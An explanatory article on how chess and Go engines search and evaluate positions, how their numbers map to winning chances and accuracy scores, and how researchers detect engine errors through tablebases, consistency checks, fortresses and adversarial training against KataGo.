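# Chess and Go engines as judges of human and machine play

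## What are chess and Go engines, and how did they overtake human players?

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that chooses a move for the player whose turn it is in a given position. It also calculates a number, called an evaluation, that shows which player has the better position and by how much. The best humans have had no realistic chance against the top chess engines since about 2006, or against the top Go engines since shortly after 2016. Few people now play seriously against engines, but players, commentators and tournament officials use them to judge moves that somebody else has made.

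In chess, each player starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that it cannot escape, and many games between strong players end in a draw. Players need to calculate exactly, because overlooking one capture can lose a game after hours of good play, but they also have to judge long-term factors such as a weak pawn or an exposed king.

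Go starts with an empty board, usually a grid of 19 by 19 lines. One player places black stones on the intersections and the other places white, taking turns. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and gets extra points in compensation, typically 7.5 according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced the engine KataGo. Players have to weigh several local fights against one another and against large areas that neither side yet owns.

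### Search and evaluation

An engine chooses moves by searching and evaluating. It searches by trying moves, then replies to those moves, then replies to the replies. The search seldom reaches the end of the game, so the engine evaluates the positions it has reached in order to compare them. The simplest chess evaluation counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

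Suppose that material is level and White has two moves worth considering. The queen can take a pawn that a black rook guards, or a knight can jump to a safe square from which it attacks an unguarded rook and an unguarded bishop at once (a fork). An engine that looks three moves ahead and then counts material gets this:

| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Material for White |
|---|---|---|---|
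| Queen takes pawn | Rook takes queen | White recaptures the rook | −3 |
| Queen takes pawn | Something harmless | Queen retreats | +1 |
| Knight forks rook and bishop | Rook moves away | Knight takes bishop | +3 |
| Knight forks rook and bishop | Bishop moves away | Knight takes rook | +5 |

A program that looked only one move ahead would take the pawn, since no other move wins material immediately. But Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the capture is worth −3 to White and the fork +3, and the engine plays the fork. Computer scientists call this rule minimax. The line it picks (fork, rook moves away, knight takes bishop) is the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides that an engine gives to support its evaluation. The principal variation shows only one path through the search and leaves out the alternatives the engine rejected.

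### Proofs and estimates

Every chess position has a correct value, even if nobody knows it. A finished game is worth 1 if White has won, 0 if Black has won and 0.5 if it is a draw. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) note in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* that one could in principle work backwards from these values to the value of every other position. Programmers have done this for all positions with few enough pieces and stored the proven results in a database called a tablebase.

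The program that builds an endgame tablebase starts by listing every position in which the player to move is in checkmate, and marks those as lost. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws. Because the program examines every reply and never estimates who stands better, its verdicts are proofs, provided that it has no bugs.

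The best-known tablebase, the Nalimov database, covers endings with up to six pieces, and some later ones reach seven. The method cannot go much further because the number of positions grows too quickly. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the total for chess at about 10<sup>47</sup>. In almost all middle-game positions, an engine therefore gives an estimate, which is usually good but sometimes badly wrong. Full-board Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, though some local questions have exact answers. Wu's training program uses an algorithm that can prove an area safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row.

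### Two ways of searching

Stockfish, a free, open-source chess engine developed by volunteers, descends from the classical design. It shortens its search with a method called alpha-beta pruning. In the fork example, once the engine has calculated that the fork is worth +3 and that rook takes queen leaves White at −3, it can reject the queen capture without examining Black's other replies, because this one already makes the capture worse than the fork. Pruning never changes the result of the search, and it saves a great deal of work.

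Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are less safe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it uses rules of thumb to extend the search along promising lines and cut it short along unpromising ones. One of these rules assumes that passing would be worse than making the best available move. That is nearly always true in chess, but in some positions a player would be better off passing, and the engine needs further rules to recognise them. As a result, Stockfish searches some lines very deeply and others barely at all.

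The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that instead uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. For each position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, roughly how likely it is to be worth playing, and an expected result for the game. These outputs guide a search that examines far fewer positions. In the tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero (an open-source chess engine) and KataGo use the same approach.

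Wu gives the rule by which KataGo decides where to look next. The search proceeds in steps called playouts, each of which walks down the tree of moves and adds one new position. At every branching the program picks the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation of everything searched so far behind that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N(c) is the number of playouts it has already had, and N is the number that all the moves together have had. Say that 100 playouts have gone to two moves. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average of 0.20 and a probability of 0.6, and so it scores 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. Move B has had 20, with an average of 0.15 and a probability of 0.3, and it scores 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31. The next playout goes to B, although A looks better so far, because the program has hardly examined B.

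The two designs also combine their evaluations of positions differently. Minimax uses only the evaluation at the end of the best line, so one badly misjudged position can determine the engine's overall assessment. The network-guided search averages the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that a network's errors then tend to cancel out.

The network learns by playing against itself. It starts with random numbers, so its first games look random. After each game, the training program adjusts the network so that its predicted result moves closer to the actual result and its move probabilities move closer to the moves the search favoured. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, this training improves the network, which in turn improves the search. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, on thousands of specialised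 chips, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Wu's main run for KataGo took 4.2 million games over 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. He also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, which is why KataGo can report a score lead, the predicted number of points by which one side will win.

The two designs have since become more similar. Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search but now evaluates positions with a neural network. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a network from Leela. Leela's evaluations are therefore less independent of Stockfish's than they appear.

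### The Elo rating

Claims about strength in both games usually come as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, uses the standard logistic curve, which one can write as

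expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − own rating)/400</sup>)

A player rated 2600 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76, per game against a player rated 2400. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, whether from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Regan puts adult beginners at around 600, masters between 2200 and 2400, and typical grandmasters between 2400 and 2600.

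The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a group of players linked by games, either against one another or against common opponents.

### The overtaking

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program in 1951 and ran it with pencil and paper; it played like a reasonable beginner. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue famously beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before, and a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Matches over the next few years were also close. Vladimir Kramnik, by then world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with another program a few months later, according to FIDE's *Surprise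 Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003).

Chess engines then pulled ahead of the best human players. In 2005 the chess machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. In late 2006 Kramnik, still world champion, lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), and in one game he overlooked a checkmate in a single move. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls it the last big match of man against machine. Kramnik won no games, but he had a favourable endgame in the first, and in 2020 Müller was still asking readers to help settle whether he could have won it.

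Programs took longer to overtake humans at Go than at chess. Counting stones reveals little about who is ahead, and according to *Learning to Play* nobody managed to write down rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn to evaluate positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned at first from databases of existing games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without the databases.

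AlphaZero applied the method to chess in 2017. In a hundred games against Stockfish 8, at one minute a move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none; 25 of the wins came with the white pieces. Miller and colleagues recall that the way AlphaZero had acquired its skill stunned the chess world more than the score did. By the Elo formula, 64 points out of 100 correspond to a gap of only about 100 points, and Stockfish soon made up ground. In early 2020, its developers estimated that Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported that the next major version added a neural network and gained about 130 more. In 2024 the team removed the last of the handwritten evaluation with Stockfish 16.1.

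Two major Stockfish releases followed in 2026. The developers report that, in their own tests, Stockfish 18, released in January, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September, gained up to 44 over version 18. Under the Elo formula, a 44-point lead gives an expected score of about 56 per cent. The developers also report that version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18, where a game pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped.

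Chess engines have much higher ratings than the best human players, but the gap cannot be measured by subtraction because humans earn their ratings against humans and engines earn theirs against other engines. Magnus Carlsen headed the human list in March 2026 with 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), while Regan gives 3544 for Stockfish 16 in 2023. If the two ratings were comparable, the difference of some 700 points would imply an expected score of 98 per cent for the engine. The Stockfish developers warn that ratings from groups with different reference points cannot be compared. Engine ratings also vary with playing conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) explains that CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, keeps separate lists for fast and slow games. Early in 2026, the same version of Stockfish was rated almost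 3800 in fast games and 3600 in slower ones.

Handicaps give a better sense of the gap, since they pit engine and human against each other directly. The Stockfish team estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Nobody played that match. A human given an extra piece can still win. In the same year, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started every game without one of its knights.

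## What does an engine's number mean?

A chess broadcast may show +1.00 while a website gives White 59 per cent in the same position, and both figures can come from the same Stockfish search. The search produces a value on Stockfish's internal scale. Stockfish converts that value into the number it displays, which a website often converts again. Each conversion is based on games between a particular kind of player, so the resulting number is meaningful only for players of that kind.

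### From pawns to chances of winning

Chess engines traditionally reported evaluations in pawns, or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, meant that White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn, and a minus sign meant that Black stood better. The unit suited programs that mostly counted material, but a one-pawn change matters more at some points on the scale than at others. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that a player who is one pawn behind can often avoid losing, while a player two pawns behind usually loses. Going from ten pawns behind to eleven makes no difference.

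When Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network, its unit of evaluation stopped corresponding to the value of a pawn. The program still displayed 208 internal units as one pawn, a figure left over from its handwritten evaluation and unrelated to the network's output. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (VandeVondele, 2022), a note attached to a change in Stockfish's code, lists the displayed advantage at which the engine won half its games against itself. It was 1.13 pawns in June 2020, 1.34 in April 2022 and 1.67 three months later. An update to the engine in those months could therefore change the number shown for a position even though the winning chances were the same.

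Stockfish 15.1, released at the end of 2022, stopped using the value of a pawn as its unit of evaluation. Since then, according to the release announcement, +1 has meant that the engine has a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The word "centipawn" is still used, but it now means a hundredth of that advantage.

A position evaluated at +1 is better than even, because the side ahead has a 50 per cent chance of winning and almost all the other games are draws. An even position is evaluated at 0.00, and it nearly always ends in a draw when two copies of Stockfish play each other.

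### How the developers fit the model

Stockfish calculates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss with a formula that has two adjustable parameters. If *v* is the internal value, then

win = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b))

loss = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b))

draw = 1 − win − loss

displayed centipawns = 100 × v / a

The parameter *a* is the internal value at which the engine wins half its games, and *b* sets how gradually the chance of winning rises around that point. Both depend on how much material the two sides have left in total, counted with the usual piece values. This total is 78 at the start of a game.

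To find *a* and *b*, the developers collect games between versions of Stockfish of nearly equal strength, with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. For each position they record the evaluation, the material and the game's eventual result. They then choose the parameters that make the observed results most probable, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) documents. The games start from openings that favour one side, because Stockfish draws almost every game against an equal opponent from a balanced opening, and draws give little information about when an advantage becomes a win.

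The most recent fit, in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (Nurnberg, 2026), uses 109 million positions from about two million games. For a material count of 58, *a* is 304 and *b* is about 61, so an internal value of 304 is displayed as +1.00 and corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning. At a value of 0, the formula gives each side a less than 1 per cent chance of winning and an almost 99 per cent chance of a draw.

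Nurnberg's parameters also show why the model includes the material count. The value of *a* is 283 on a full board and 344 with only 17 points of material left, so the engine needs a larger internal advantage late in the game to have the same chance of winning. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*, already accounted for this in the first version of the model, using the move number instead of material. He noted that +1 was more likely to be a win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame.

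The developers have to repeat the fit because each new network can change the scale of the internal values. The correction is usually small. In January, for example, Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, moved the constant from 377 to 385. The September change, from 385 to 304, was much larger. A position that Stockfish used to show as +0.78 now appears as roughly +1.00. Only the displayed numbers changed, and the engine chooses the same moves as before. But evaluations from the summer and autumn of 2026 may be on different scales.

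Stockfish derives the chances of a win, draw and loss from its internal value and the material, so all positions with an evaluation of 0.00 and the same material get the same chance of a draw, whether dull or wild. Leela's network has predicted the three results separately since July 2019, so it can give such positions different chances of a draw. LCZero compares two drawn games from the final of TCEC 17, an engine tournament. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 to the end, while Leela put the chance of a draw below one half until about move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a near-certain draw from early on.

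The expected score, which Elo ratings also use, combines the chances of winning, drawing and losing into one number. In LCZero's sample output, White has a 39.5 per cent chance of winning, 32.4 of drawing and 28.1 of losing, so White's expected score is 39.5 plus half of 32.4, or 55.7 per cent. AlphaZero and the early versions of Leela produced only the expected score. A player who is almost certain to draw has an expected score of about 50 per cent but almost no chance of winning, so "win probability", a common name for the expected score, is misleading.

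### The same evaluation in human games

The free chess site Lichess converts Stockfish's centipawns into a figure it calls Win%:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Lichess's formula gives a Win% of 59 at 100 centipawns. A user on the Lichess forum asked, in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, how that could be right if Stockfish's documentation puts the chance of winning at 50 per cent. Another user replied, correctly, that the Stockfish curve comes from engine games and the Lichess curve from human ones. The two figures also measure different things. Lichess describes Win% as the chance of winning, but the figures for White and Black always add up to 100, which leaves no room for draws. Win% is therefore an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. Stockfish's expected score at 100 centipawns is about 75 per cent,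 because half the games are won and the other half drawn, and this is the figure to compare with Lichess's 59 per cent.

Lichess fitted its curve to games among players rated 2300 on the site. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the blogger jk_182 suspected that grandmasters would do better in slow games. He analysed about 4,500 recent games from top tournaments, large open tournaments and the chess olympiad, and kept those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points. He calculated how well players scored after reaching a given evaluation. Lichess's formula fitted these results best when he roughly doubled its constant, to 0.007545, which implies an expected score of 68 per cent at +1.

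The table compares the curves. Kominek (2023), in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, took the Stockfish figures from the engine's model at the time. The last two columns follow from the fitted formulas.

| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself, wins | Stockfish against itself, expected score | Grandmasters, expected score | Lichess players, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
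| +0.50 | 5.4% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 49.7% | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 94.5% | 97% | 76% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% | 68% |

The comparison is rough, because the fits may use different versions of Stockfish, and its scale has changed. Still, at +0.50 humans have a higher expected score than the engine, because human defenders often fail to hold draws that an equally strong engine would nearly always hold. At +1.50 the engine almost always wins, while grandmasters still often fail to win. From about +3 upwards, jk_182 found that players scored less than the grandmaster formula predicts, and he got a better fit with a curve that rises more slowly towards 100 per cent.

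Weaker players are less likely to win a winning position. In *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, the Lichess user plentifulnoodles found that players in an amateur league with 45 minutes each still scored about 20 per cent when five pawns behind. He also took samples of 1,000 three-minute games at different rating levels. Against opponents of their own strength, players of every level scored about the same from equal positions, but the levels differed in how reliably players won winning positions and saved losing ones. One-minute games were the most erratic, and he found little difference between the longer time limits.

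Even for one kind of player, the likely result depends on much that an evaluation leaves out. *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (Hamood, 2026), a preprint, describes a model trained on about 266,000 slow games between players rated at least 2400. The model combines Stockfish's evaluations with the output of a network that imitates human play and with other features of the position and the game. On 4.17 million positions from games it had not trained on, the average gap between the predicted chances and the observed frequencies was 0.2 percentage points. When such a model gives White a 30 per cent chance of winning, White wins about 30 per cent of the time. This test doesn't show that the model can tell which games White will win, because a model that gave every position the overall average would also pass.

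### From evaluations to accuracy scores

Websites also sum up a player's moves in an accuracy score, a percentage that depends on how much the moves cost. An accuracy score differs from a match rate, the share of moves that equal the engine's first choice, because a second-best move that costs nothing still gets full marks. Lichess compares the Win% before and after each move and calculates

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × drop in Win%) − 3.1669

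A move that doesn't lower Win% scores 100 per cent, and one that lowers it by 80 points scores zero. In principle no move can raise Win%, because the figure before the move is already based on the best move available.

Suppose a player at +300 centipawns makes a mistake and falls to 0. Win% drops from 75.1 to 50, a loss of about 25 points, and the move scores about 31 per cent. Another player falls from +900 to +600. That is also a loss of 300 centipawns, but Win% drops only from 96.5 to 90.1, about 6 points, and the move scores about 75 per cent. The older measure, average centipawn loss, treats the two mistakes as equal, although the first turned a likely win into an even position and the second probably didn't change the result.

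Lichess scores a game by taking the midpoint of two averages of its move scores. The first is a weighted average that gives more weight to moves from parts of the game where Win% swung a lot. To set the weights, Lichess divides the game into overlapping windows, usually of about ten half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), and calculates the standard deviation of Win% in each. The second is the harmonic mean, which is the number of moves divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. Low scores pull it down more than they would an ordinary average.

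If a player makes nine perfect moves and one that scores 31 per cent, the plain average is 93 per cent. If the bad move gets three times the weight of each other move, the weighted average is 83 per cent. The harmonic mean is 82 per cent, so the game score is about 82. Lichess chose this method because it better matched what players expected of an accuracy score, which is a reasonable aim for a website but gives the result no exact meaning.

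The scores also depend heavily on the kind of game. Lichess warns that they don't measure how hard the best moves were to find, and that a player can get a very high score because the opponent blundered early and every later move was easy. Long drawn endings also raise scores. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, a post on the blog Chess Engine Lab, examines a game from the 2026 Candidates tournament in which Javokhir Sindarov, with Black, built up a winning position against Matthias Blübaum, lost his advantage in one move, and drew after a long, equal ending. Lichess's method gives Blübaum 95.5 per cent and Sindarov 94.3. Counting only the first 32 moves lowers the scores to 92.8 and 90.6.

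The same post proposes a score that is easier to interpret. A score of 80 per cent would mean that the player lost less expected score per move than in 80 per cent of slow games between players rated above 2500. Blübaum gets 69.7 and Sindarov 73.2, so the two methods rank the players in opposite order. Lichess's calculation gives Sindarov's one large mistake more weight than a plain average does. The percentile score is even more sensitive to the ending. Without the ending, Blübaum's score drops to 21.7 and Sindarov's to 26.7.

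An accuracy of 90 per cent on one site can't be compared with 90 per cent on another. Lichess notes that sites use different formulas, engines and search depths. Depth matters because an engine that searches one move further may lower its evaluation even after the best move, so the player loses accuracy without having made a mistake.

Scores from a single site can also shift over time. Lichess says it analyses games with the latest Stockfish, and an advantage that the engine showed as +2.34 before September 2026 now appears as about +3.00. If a move reduces that advantage to zero, Lichess's formulas score the move at 39 per cent on the old scale and 31 per cent on the new one, unless the site adjusts its constants to compensate.

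### Win rate and score lead in Go

KataGo estimates both the score lead, which is the predicted winning margin in points, and the win rate, which is the chance that a player will win. White's usual compensation for moving second includes half a point, so a game can't be drawn, and the win rate is also the expected score if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The win rate describes games between players of KataGo's own strength, because the network learned it from games against itself. If two amateurs reach a position with a win rate of 90 per cent, the result may still be in doubt.

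KataGo's win probability and score lead often change by very different amounts, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. How much a lost point lowers the win probability therefore depends on how close the game is and how much of it remains undecided. A simple model of this assumes that the final margin varies around the score lead in a bell curve, with a standard deviation that shrinks as the players settle more of the board. The figures below illustrate the model and are not KataGo's output.

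| Situation | Spread of the final margin | Score lead before and after the mistake | Win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, even game | 20 points | +1 to −1 | 52% to 48% |
| Late endgame, close game | 1 point | +1 to −1 | 84% to 16% |
| Middlegame, one side far ahead | 10 points | +40 to +20 | almost 100% to 98% |

Each of the first two mistakes loses two points, but the one in the endgame lowers the win rate by 68 percentage points and the one in the opening by only 4. The third mistake loses twenty points and hardly affects the win rate.

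A student who sorts a game's mistakes by win rate will find the moves that decided the result, but may miss a serious misjudgement by the player who was already winning. Sorting by score lead brings up that misjudgement, but puts the two-point slip that lost a close game far down the list. The choice of measure also affects how an engine plays. A program that maximises only its win rate gains nothing from a larger margin, so it may give up points for safety when it is ahead. A human who copies those moves in an even game will just lose the points.

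## When is an engine wrong, and how is that discovered?

Even a well-fitted formula gives the wrong winning chances if the engine has misjudged the position. A stronger player could once point out such mistakes, but no human is now strong enough to overrule a top engine on judgement alone. Researchers instead compare engines with exact answers where these exist, look for contradictions among an engine's own evaluations, and study unusual positions in which a simple argument can replace calculation. They also train programs solely to beat one particular engine.

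### Comparison with exact answers

A tablebase can show whether an engine's moves are right or wrong without using anyone's opinion. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used one to test Leela Chess Zero. They took the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, kings included, and kept every position in which the player to move could spoil a win or a draw. A move that spoiled the result counted as a mistake, while a needlessly slow win counted as correct. They compared a strong network with a weak one from very early in training, testing each without search and with a search of 400 playouts.

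There were 20.6 million positions with four pieces. The mistakes in them add up as follows:

| | Network alone | With 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network with search made one mistake per roughly 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. More than half of the 714 mistakes came from one ending, king and pawn against king and pawn.

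The remaining mistakes tend to occur where the network's evaluation misdirects the search. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network gave the drawing move the best evaluation. The search concentrated on that move, and Leela switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 playouts. In another position, the network without search chose the winning pawn move, but with searches of up to 1,600 playouts Leela chose a drawing move instead. From 2,700 playouts on, it played the pawn move again.

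Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on endings with three to five pieces. They mostly tested the networks without search and set both engines to a rating of 2850, so the results don't describe either engine at full strength. Stockfish's network chose a wrong move in 1.5 per cent of the winning positions and 1.7 per cent of the drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.3 and 1.1 per cent. Some endings were much harder than others. With queen against rook, Stockfish's network chose a wrong move in 9.6 per cent of the drawn positions. When the researchers added a search of up to 400 positions in four of the endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

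In Go, some endgames split into small fights with safe stones between them, and a solver can work out the exact value of each fight and combine the results. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 problems from the book *Mathematical Go*. In each problem White moves first and, with perfect play, wins by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 per cent of the problems on its own and in 74 per cent with 100 playouts.

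The researchers also had the solver play out nine of the problems, slightly modified, and collected the 126 positions that resulted. Many of these have between four and ten winning moves, whereas the original problems have only one or two. With 100 playouts, KataGo chose a winning move in 98 per cent of the positions. With 500 playouts, it won 90.8 per cent of its matches against the solver from the same positions. A single mistake is enough to lose a match, which helps explain why this figure is lower. KataGo won every match from another set of 371 mostly easy positions, so the 90.8 per cent shouldn't be taken as its general success rate in endgames.

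More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the strong network's search from 100 playouts to 102,400, its success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 playouts and later dropped it for a losing one. Its evaluations of the winning and losing moves were so close that the choice was largely chance. In another problem, KataGo gave every move a win rate below 40 per cent, including the only winning one. Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned exactly how to rank several similar-looking moves by value, and that it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. That small difference changes the winner in a game decided by half a point.

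Solving a game exactly can also show that programs are weaker than people assumed. Husna and Müller give the example of awari, a board game that researchers solved completely in 2002. Two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. In chess, Haque (2021) extended the tests to five-piece endings in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a thesis with the same title as the later paper. Husna and Müller report that some of these endings were far beyond Leela's strongest network, even with deep search.

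### Contradictions between evaluations

Where no exact answer exists, an engine can still contradict itself. Suppose that two positions must have the same value under the rules of chess. If the engine evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, and a checker can know this without knowing which one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela and Stockfish in this way, using four rules:

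- If White and Black swap set-ups, and the turn to move swaps with them, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- On a board with no pawns and no castling, directions don't matter, so turning or reflecting the whole board changes nothing.
- If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after that move.
- If a player makes the best move, the value should also stay the same, so an engine's evaluation should hardly change after the move it recommends.

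A beginner can check each of these rules. An engine's evaluations don't automatically follow them, because a rotated board is a different input to the network, and training doesn't guarantee the same output.

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela with 400 playouts, enough for superhuman play. For three of the rules they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and took the largest difference among the versions of each position. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's expected score differed by more than a given number of percentage points.

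| Change to the position | More than 2.5 points | More than 12.5 points | More than 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection, no pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small contradictions in an engine's evaluations are common, and large ones are rare. Rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

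More search reduces the contradictions slowly. With eight times as many playouts, the number of failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. The researchers also used a guided search to find failures more efficiently. They started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest contradictions, exchanged pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. With Leela at 1,600 playouts, random sampling found differences of more than 25 points in 0.05 per cent of positions, while the guided search found them in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. An engine's failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore a poor predictor of how often it fails on positions selected to mislead it.

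Stockfish 15.1 failed the same checks, and large differences were more frequent than with Leela. When the colours were swapped, for example, its expected score changed by more than 25 points in 0.9 per cent of positions. But Stockfish's expected score rises so steeply around +1 that a modest change in the internal value can produce a large difference, so the higher frequency doesn't make Leela the more reliable engine.

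Consistency is also easier to achieve than correctness. If an engine gives White +5 in a drawn position and gives Black the same advantage when the colours are swapped, it passes the consistency test even though both evaluations are wrong.

### Fortresses

Some drawn positions of this kind are fortresses, in which one side has much less material but the other cannot break through. In the diagram below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. K stands for king, R for rook and P for pawn. White's pawns move up the board.

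```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . p . p . p . p
4  p P p P p P p P
3  P . P . P . P .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  R . . . K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is two rooks ahead, worth ten points by the simple count, but cannot win. Every pawn is blocked by the enemy pawn in front of it, and pawns capture only diagonally forward, where there is nothing to take. The fourth row is full, so no piece can cross it. White's rooks can't capture a black pawn because a white pawn always stands in the way, and White's king can't approach one without stepping into check. If a rook goes to b3, a black pawn can take it, but Black can instead keep moving the king back and forth along the top rows. After fifty moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

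This argument covers every possible continuation, while an engine must examine them one by one. The fifty-move draw is a hundred half-moves away, so a search of thirty or forty half-moves doesn't reach it and finds White still two rooks ahead at the end of every line. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a similar position, in which White's rooks can move freely but achieve nothing. Stockfish evaluated it as clearly winning for White until someone played enough moves to bring the fifty-move limit within reach of the search. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

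The essay also recounts a puzzle that its author and a friend spent hours on before deciding it was a draw. The engine first marked their answer as wrong, but its evaluation changed to a draw as they stepped through its own line. The exact position is lost, so nobody can check this story. But the constructed example is enough to support the essay's main claim that Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every human.

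A commenter replied that the weakness would be easy to fix. The developers test each change to Stockfish in a long series of games against the existing version, and code for recognising fortresses has not won enough extra games to justify its complexity. If so, the error remains because it hardly affects results. The author answered that fortresses are a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that engines evaluate a position piecemeal while humans can take in the whole. He pointed to composed puzzles hundreds of moves long, which people can solve because they see that each move is forced, but which engines fail to solve because there are too many branches to search.

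According to the January 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18, the new version detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier ones, partly because of a technique called correction history, which adjusts evaluations based on patterns the engine finds during the search. The technique suits fortresses, where the search repeatedly fails to convert the supposed advantage. But the announcement gives no figures, and the engine could still misjudge many such positions even if it has improved on average.

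### Training a program to beat the engine

Recognising a fortress depends on a person happening to see why it holds. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, automated the search for weaknesses. They trained an opponent, called the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights. They began training against early, weak versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary started to win.

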